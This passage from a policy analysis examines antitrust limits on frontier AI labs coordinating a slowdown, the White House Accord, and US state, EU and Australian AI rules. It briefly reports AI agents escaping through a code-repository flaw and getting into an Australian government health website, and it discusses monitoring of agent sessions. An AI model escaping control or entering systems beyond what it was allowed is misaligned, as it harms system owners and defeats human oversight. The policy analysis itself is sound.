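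John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said in Clubic that the labs had limited their options by their choice of words. They could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. That framing would help if the labs agreed only on protocols, but a court would recognise it as a pretext if their emails showed that they had agreed on a pace.

Labs could also break the law by agreeing to hold back safety measures. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that companies that do so could face a charge of fixing quality. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. SAFA's standards should therefore set a minimum and leave each lab free to do more.

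### What existing law protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 can give a standards body some protection. It requires courts to judge the body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, not triple that amount.

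To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A body run by three labs might fail this test, which gives SAFA another reason to admit smaller companies and open-model developers. The law protects the organisation but not the companies taking part. If the founders used a SAFA committee to agree on a six-week delay, a customer could still sue them for treble damages.

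An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives similar protection to joint research. Labs could use it to develop better monitoring tools together. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection as only partial, and the act excludes most agreements that restrict a participant's separate research, as a joint slowdown would.

Before carrying out a plan, the labs can also ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department answers in a business review letter. In 2000 it cleared a proposal for electricity companies to share information about cyber threats. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both agencies can act quickly. During the pandemic in 2020, they promised to answer health-related requests within seven days.

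A letter covers only the plan the companies described, and the department can change its mind. Customers and state attorneys general can still sue, though courts may find the agencies' views persuasive, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out.

Companies have much stronger protection when they lobby together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if it would hurt their rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for compulsory waiting periods, but the immunity would not cover an agreement to adopt those periods among themselves in the meantime. In 1990 the Supreme Court considered a boycott by lawyers in Washington, DC, who had refused new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. It held that the boycott was illegal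 per se, even though the lawyers' lobbying was lawful. Labs that jointly stopped training until Congress acted would risk the same result, although they could point out that they were not asking for more money.

The immunity also does not protect companies that manipulate a private standards body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members. The meeting voted 394 to 390 against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. Although many states adopted the association's code as law, the Supreme Court refused to treat lobbying the association like lobbying a government. A SAFA founder that packed a committee to keep open-weight models from passing a test would run a similar risk.

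The president has a more powerful tool than any of these. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and gives them a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The president has to find that there is a threat to national defence, and the attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, so he seemed unlikely to sponsor one.

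### Four agreements among three labs

Suppose labs A, B and C make most of the world's frontier models and are considering four agreements. No court has ruled on anything quite like them, so the ranking below is a judgement based on older cases.

| Legal risk | Agreement | Likely treatment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Share incident reports | Rule of reason | The reports reveal release plans or unreleased capabilities |
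| Low to moderate | Adopt a common test | Rule of reason | The founders design the test to exclude rivals |
| High | Refuse to release any model that fails | Uncertain, could be condemned outright | Each lab lets its rivals limit what it may sell |
| Highest | Delay pretraining by six weeks together | Could well be condemned outright | The delay is the whole agreement |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. An incident report that describes how an agent escaped through a flaw in a shared code repository, and includes the fix, is close to what the agencies had in mind. But if lab A adds that the model is due in March and writes better code than anything on sale, labs B and C can plan their own releases around it. A neutral body could collect the reports and remove such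 details before passing the reports on.

Companies have long agreed on standards, which help customers compare products. If labs agree on a common test, each stays free to release a model that does badly on it, so no lab's output depends on the others. The legal danger comes from what the test measures and who gets to take it, as in the conduit case. But Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing even when it is clearly beneficial.

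If the labs agree not to release a model that fails a safety test, lab A gives up control over whether to sell its own model. The labs' best defence would be that the test is objective, that independent experts run it, and that A may release the model as soon as it passes. Lab A can still beat B by making a safe model first, so the labs continue to compete. But A's customers lose a product they might have preferred, because A made a promise to its competitors. A judge could see the agreement as a safety standard or as a cartel.

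Felstead discusses a more ambitious scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which if one developer's model fails a test, the others must also pause work on similar models. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failure would still limit another's output. Each lab would be legally safer deciding separately not to release a model that fails, and publishing that rule.

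The risk grows if the labs try to impose the result on outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association refused to approve a new gas burner, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court treated the alleged boycott as illegal per se. A cloud company can decide on its own not to host models that failed SAFA's tests. But if it promised the three founders that it wouldn't host them, an excluded developer could bring a similar claim.

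A **joint six-week delay** isn't part of a larger project, has no test that a lab could pass to start pretraining sooner, and applies however safe the next model might be. The labs could argue that courts condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and that pretraining is research, so a short delay might not hold up any product. But the delay improves safety only if it slows the arrival of stronger models, so any evidence the labs offer that it works also helps the plaintiff show that it restricts competition. The labs could reduce the risk by tying the delay to a specific safeguard, so that each lab starts once an auditor confirms its model weights are secure.

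The last two agreements also show why an effective slowdown is hard to make lawful. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists. A slowdown also has to include nearly every frontier lab, which makes it harder to protect legally. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed protecting research collaborations whose members hold up to 25 per cent of a market. Two start-ups could qualify, but a slowdown that broad would always exceed a limit like this.

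In the milder version of the two-lab example, the labs may be able to avoid an agreement. Embedded evaluators could publish evidence that lab A has slowed, and lab B could then decide for itself whether to do the same. The labs would have to be careful with conditional promises, because "we will wait if you wait" sounds like an offer. Anthropic came close to making such a promise in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too.

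### The waiver dispute

Companies had little official guidance when Amodei published his September essay. AI Central reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by the summer.

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. It's unclear how much this would achieve, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't promise that customers or the states won't. A waiver for conversations might also not cover the slowdown agreement they were meant to produce.

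OpenAI disagreed, with Lehane saying on 15 September that its talks with Anthropic and Google did not require a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* noted that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a broader slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic may both have been right, since sharing information and writing standards are much less legally risky than agreeing on a pace of development.

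The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. He thought regulation would keep new competitors out, while an exemption would let the established companies coordinate. The combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", he said, Mondaq reports. A month earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). From his point of view, a slowdown would weaken competition that was working well.

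Ferguson's objection is strong against a broad exemption, especially if the same companies also help write the regulations. It is much weaker against an exemption for incident reports, because a newcomer loses nothing when OpenAI tells Google how an agent escaped. Sacks went further and called the request a pretext for building a cartel. He also complained that small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of regulation.

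The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet with any frontier lab but said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by 7 October companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. This would allow a coordinated slowdown, so it would go considerably further than a waiver for conversations.

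Few antitrust specialists supported an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already permits legitimate work on safety. Most of the experts asked in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One feared that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too.

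Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exception that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable, citing an unnamed source in a Bloomberg report, reports that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. The exception would make the first of the four agreements legally safer but would not protect a joint delay.

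### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions. They want to represent subscribers across the country. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint relies mainly on the public endorsements of 12 September, along with a July statement by lab employees. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

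On the public evidence, the claim looks weak. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Neither Amodei nor the three executives who backed him committed to a slower pace in September. The case would become more serious if the plaintiffs got far enough to obtain the labs' private messages and found mentions of release dates in them.

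### European competition law

An American waiver would not protect the labs in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), which discusses pricing algorithms, the Commission can do this without proving a formal agreement, because proof of a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough.

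Clubic compares the labs' plans to a case in which carmakers worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission imposed fines of about $1 billion. The labs would say their case differs because they would be delaying something dangerous, while the carmakers withheld an improvement that benefited the public.

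European law can take this into account. An agreement can be lawful if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to allow washing-machine makers with more than 90 per cent of European sales to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the benefits to the environment as well as lower electricity bills. An agreement to withhold models that fail a safety test resembles this case more than a six-week delay does, because the manufacturers could still develop better machines as fast as they liked.

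Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would ask the labs how the EU could support their efforts to pace the frontier, Fladgate reports. That suggests some political goodwill, but the labs would still need to show that a particular agreement met the conditions.

### A real obstacle or an excuse?

The best argument that antitrust law is a real obstacle is that it affects companies long before any court rules. The subscribers sued within a week over an agreement that may not exist. A lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and suits by state attorneys general, none of which a friendly Justice Department can rule out. The lab would be taking these risks for a contract it couldn't enforce. Even a lab that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might therefore take its lawyers' advice not to sign an agreement.

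The damages a lab might owe subscribers would likely be small relative to its spending. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-week delay made the service worth 5 per cent less. Subscribers would have paid $600 million over those six weeks and lost $30 million, or $90 million when trebled. A company that spends $10 billion a year spends that much in a little over three days. Claims by business customers could add a lot to the total, and an injunction could end the slowdown, but a lab that believes it is preventing a catastrophe should be willing to take some legal risk.

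The case for calling antitrust law an excuse is strongest for steps that labs can already take, such as sharing incident reports, writing common tests, letting in evaluators and delaying their own models. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a binding contract in September to test each other's commercial models, so fear of antitrust law had not stopped them from cooperating. When Woodward offered the labs a meeting, none had yet asked for one, although Anthropic had publicly requested a waiver five days earlier.

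Antitrust law is a reason for the labs to be careful with most of SAFA's reported work, but not a good reason to delay it. It is a real and serious obstacle to a joint six-week pause. An agreement not to release unsafe models carries a legal risk somewhere between the two, and a business review letter would be most useful for that kind of agreement. The labs could send the Justice Department the test, the threshold and the rules for independent auditors, and ask for an answer. A refusal would show that they need Congress to act. If the labs never ask, it will be harder to believe that antitrust law is stopping them.

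Amodei's November plan would avoid the problem if it became law. Felstead notes that obeying a legal duty to stop is plainly not a conspiracy, so labs would need no waiver if Congress imposed a waiting period on all of them. But Congress had passed no such law by 2 December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

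## The White House Accord and the laws an industry body would meet

With no law from Congress, the closest thing to a national rule for frontier labs is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first pacing essay. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump wants the government to use for AI.

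### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories include SAFA's three founders and the three executives who had raised concerns about a federally supervised regulator, so any text both groups could accept was likely to be general.

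Each company promises four layers of controls, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

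The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The board committee could also help, because directors who hear directly from auditors and safety staff would find it harder to claim later that they had not been told of a problem. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack.

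But the Accord has no capability thresholds, so each company decides how dangerous a model has to be before the company does anything differently. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method either. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", so the result depends on what the company intended. A lab that decides to monitor only 5 per cent of its agents' sessions, and does so, passes. Outside certification of Responsible Care had the same weakness.

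The companies also announced no penalties. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the four layers lets one company inspect another, and the auditors report to the board of the company they audit. A lab would learn little about its rivals from the Accord unless those rivals chose to publish more.

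The Accord also doesn't require anyone to slow down. A lab could put all four layers in place and still double the speed of its development. In the two-lab example, the harsher version needs a penalty and the milder one needs information, and the Accord provides neither.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is close to SAFA's planned work but also includes Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They could use these meetings to agree on common thresholds. Trump's signature doesn't exempt the meetings from antitrust law, so discussing release dates there would carry the same legal risk as discussing them elsewhere.

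### The dates set in December

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. The other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who was suspicious of an antitrust exemption for AI companies, and they report to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that the group at first had no stated role in enforcing the Accord. Clayton said after the group's first meeting that it had agreed on a "protocol and path" for making sure the companies carried out the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

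Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines, which CNA (2026) reported, citing a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

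These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor or convened a committee, but they are little help in judging the quality of the work. The auditors are due up to a month before the minimum standards they would presumably use, and the statement sets no date for a first audit report. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. Shared, public standards, which the Accord lacked in September, would add much more to it than six private documents.

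### What Washington says about slowing down

The administration holds that the companies may be careful but the country must stay ahead of China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Trump told CBS News that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. El Cronista reported that by early October he had ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders were asking for it.

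House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if the people pushing the frontier "want to slow that down, that's fine", but that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He warned against "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He also told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to know the details, Scripps News reported. By the end of the month he was saying that technical progress had made the House AI task force's recommendations obsolete.

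Johnson would allow a voluntary slowdown but opposes a compulsory one. Each lab would then have to either slow down alone, at a competitive disadvantage, or agree with its rivals to slow down and risk an antitrust lawsuit.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Hakeem Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as speaker in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

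This still isn't enough to pass a law over Trump's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to reach that. A bill's supporters therefore have to persuade either Trump or many Republicans in Congress, all of whom can cite the Accord as a reason to wait.

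### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Companies have made voluntary promises at the White House before. In July 2023, under President Biden, seven AI companies made eight commitments, including testing models for dangers before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, and letting outsiders report weaknesses. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Of the Accord's six signatories, only xAI had not taken part.

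In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

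A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that earned credit. The company may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Testing models before release is useful to a developer anyway, so a high score might reflect ordinary business practice.

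The results are still a reason to worry about the Accord, because companies have little incentive to spend money on keeping promises that outsiders can't check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of what they have done. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding an independent auditor, who can examine security measures that would be unsafe to publish. The public would benefit from this only if the auditor could at least say whether the company had passed.

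### Four ways a private body can stand to the law

SAFA's value will depend partly on how its standards relate to legislation. A private body can take the place of law, prepare for it, write standards the law recognises, or use powers the law gives it.

| Relation | Who has the final say | What a company risks by ignoring the body | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces law | The private body | Its reputation and some customers | Hollywood's film ratings |
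| Prepares for law | The private body, until legislators act | The same, until a law takes over | The 2023 White House commitments |
| Writes standards that law recognises | A public authority that accepts or rejects the standards | Having to prove compliance in another way | The EU's harmonised standards |
| Exercises delegated power | A public supervisor | Fines or the right to do business | FINRA |

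Voluntary commitments that prepare for law can look the same for years as commitments that replace it. The 2023 companies said they intended theirs to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force," which made them, at least on paper, a temporary substitute. The Accord is vaguer. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but sets no date or condition for doing so. Duball reports that Zuckerberg called it "a start". Whether the Accord prepares for law or replaces it will depend on what its signatories do when a serious bill comes up for a vote.

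### State laws that could make a private standard enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which several labs had been doing voluntarily since 2023. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

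A SAFA hacking test that all the leading labs used could become such a practice. The duty to explain is weak by itself, but SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If Google wrote SAFA's test into its framework and then skipped it, Google would break California law as well as its promise to competitors.

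Labs could use the same route to commit to a slower pace. If Anthropic added its 14-day waiting period to its framework, it would be legally bound to keep it. The penalty for breaking it would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a year, and Anthropic could later remove the wait if it published the change and explained why. Because each lab would make its own commitment to the public, this carries less antitrust risk than a contract between labs, as long as they did not coordinate their commitments.

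New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SAFA could help by writing a common incident form, but New York's officials would decide whether a company had reported properly.

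Two more California bills deal directly with private examiners. One of them, SB 813, would in its 2025 form let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would help a developer defend itself in court if its model injured somebody or damaged property. This comes close to delegated power, because a private body's decision would affect the rights of people who never agreed to its rules.

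The legal protection would give labs a strong reason to join. If the attorney general designated several certifiers and let developers choose, it would also give labs a reason to look for the most lenient one. The factories in Gujarat did much the same with their pollution auditors. The attorney general could withdraw a designation, but probably only after the certifier had approved models it shouldn't have. Amodei's November outline avoids this danger by keeping companies liable for carelessness even when they obey the rules.

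The 2025 version of AB 1405 focuses on auditors. It would require them to register with a state agency before carrying out the audits it covers, and would give people a way to report misconduct. A register helps customers and officials identify an auditor, but it doesn't show that the auditor can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. SAFA could test that ability through its planned qualifications, for example by asking a registered auditor to find ten flaws deliberately hidden in a test system.

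### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state rules

The FRONTIER Act is a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have private, independent organisations evaluate models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported. The bill uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

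Those evaluators' power would depend on what happens after a bad result. They would be expert advisers if they only sent evidence to the regulator, but they would have delegated power if a developer couldn't proceed without their approval. The courts would then probably want the regulator to be able to overrule them, as the SEC can overrule FINRA. SAFA could train the evaluators in either role, but its founders' control over the rules would be much harder to defend if developers needed the evaluators' approval.

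Section 9(b) of the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). These are the main subjects of the California and New York laws, so the bill's effect on those laws depends largely on whether "new" exempts rules that states have already passed. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a "floor" that would let states keep stricter laws. Amodei also wants this in most areas.

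Whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules matters for SAFA. If Congress barred stricter state rules but left the federal evaluations vague, companies could fill the gap with their own standards, and no state could correct them. If federal law set only a floor, California could still require a better test.

The White House has opposed state AI laws even when Republicans wrote them. In a February 2026 letter, it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee unanimously, but it died in the Senate after the letter. A December 2025 executive order had also set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

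### Europe's recognised standards

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of a law that recognises privately written standards without letting the writers judge who complies. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

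Until Europe has a harmonised standard, a provider can use an approved code of practice to show that it complies. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

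Independent experts drafted the code in 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code asks for outside evaluations, with some exceptions, and sets reporting deadlines that depend on how serious an incident is. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

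SAFA couldn't issue a harmonised standard itself, because only three European organisations can. It could offer them its tests, or the Commission could use the tests to judge whether a provider's own method is adequate. European officials would keep the final say. A harmonised standard creates the legal presumption only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, so the drafters can't change a company's duties just by revising it.

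American legislators would need something similar. If a law required labs to pass "SAFA's current hacking test", the founders could weaken the law by making the test easier, but if it named one fixed version, new models might make that version useless within months. An agency could avoid both problems by reviewing each new version quickly and adopting it only if it was at least as demanding as the last.

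### Australia starts with the regulator

Australia plans to create a public regulator before there is an industry body for it to supervise. On 10 November 2026 its government announced protections that would be mandatory for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, and a new regulator that would enforce them with "significant penalties". Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The same day, the government published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website.

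Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for companies. They would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and respond as standards change. Like the EU's rules, these duties would apply inside a lab before it releases a model, but they include no limit on the pace of development.

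The government has not yet published draft legislation. Piper Alderman lists the questions it still has to answer, including which companies count as frontier developers, what a "serious risk" is, how soon "rapidly" means, and how much access evaluators get to secret material. SAFA's working group is trying to answer several of the same questions. If it publishes its answers in time, Australia could adopt the definitions while keeping the power to inspect and punish.

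Piper Alderman also notes that the announcement doesn't mention "limited use protections", which would restrict how officials could use a company's voluntary reports against it. Such protections might encourage labs to admit near misses, much as INPO's confidentiality encourages plant workers to. They should not protect the harmful conduct, or a lab could reduce its liability by reporting an attack before anyone else discovered it.

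### Would SAFA delay legislation or help write it?

People in power already use voluntary action as a substitute for legislation, which is the best evidence that SAFA would delay it. Sacks praised Hollywood's ratings for sparing the film industry stricter rules, and Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for the federal law that Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks.

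It is harder to show that the Accord has delayed anything so far. Trump opposed federal rules before the companies signed it, and Congress was already stuck. The risk of delay is greater in early 2027. The companies' January deadlines fall on the 31st, and the Super Intelligence Force's report is due around 1 February if its 120 days run from Trump's announcement of the group. By then the new Congress will be starting work on its own bills. Opponents of those bills could point to the six new auditors and six board committees and ask for a year to see how they do.

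Some Republican senators whose votes a bill would need might find that argument reasonable. But a working private system could also make a law easier to pass. A lab that already pays for audits has less to lose from compulsory ones, and may want its rivals to pay for them too. Legislators could see what the audits cost and which tests work before requiring them.

Some precedent supports the claim that legislators need the industry's standards. California could require safety frameworks in 2025 partly because labs had already shown what they looked like. The FRONTIER Act would need qualified evaluators, and Australia needs workable definitions. Officials need technical knowledge from the labs, but they don't have to let the labs draft the rules or wait for them to agree. The EU produced its code less than a year after the AI Act took effect, and independent experts drafted it.

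SAFA would probably help legislators most with questions of method, such as how many times to repeat a hacking test or what an incident report should contain. Its advice would be less reliable on how much danger is acceptable, how large the penalty should be, and when a lab must slow down, because its founders have the most to lose from a strict answer. Those decisions also concern risks to the public, so elected officials should make them.

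Congress could use SAFA's work without letting SAFA stall regulation. A law could set the duties, penalties and starting date immediately, and give private bodies a few months to propose tests. If they missed the deadline or proposed weak tests, the regulator would write its own. Article 56 of the AI Act is similar. It let the Commission impose common rules if the code of practice was not ready by 2 August 2025 or was not good enough. The drafters missed the Act's 2 May deadline but published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the Commission could have used this power.

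## A slowdown across borders: the employees' letter, the Paris call and China

American, European and Australian laws bind only the companies that operate in those markets, and some labs close to the frontier are Chinese. Employees of the frontier labs raised this problem in a short public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, more than six weeks before Amodei's first pacing essay.

### What the employees asked for

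The signatories asked the US government to back an international project to build the "technical and governance tools needed" to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that labs may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. In their view, society might need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for a joint slowdown don't exist yet.

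The employees did not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this was the key to the letter's success, because people could sign without agreeing on whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it and said he did not know whether labs would ever have to slow down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so.

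The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the public list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The remaining 18 included staff of smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, which SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

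Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz called xAI's absence conspicuous. He also cites a count, based on headcounts from LinkedIn, that puts the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what senior researchers think than of what most employees do, though many who had not signed may not have seen it in its first day.

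Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement from the month before. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the letter was too soft. He objected that "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless once machines were rapidly improving themselves, and that the wording made an extreme danger sound like an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it had to be, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

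### How outsiders could check a slowdown

The letter doesn't specify the tools. Researchers have mainly proposed three kinds: declarations and inspections of large training runs, monitoring of data centres and chips, and outside evaluators inside the labs.

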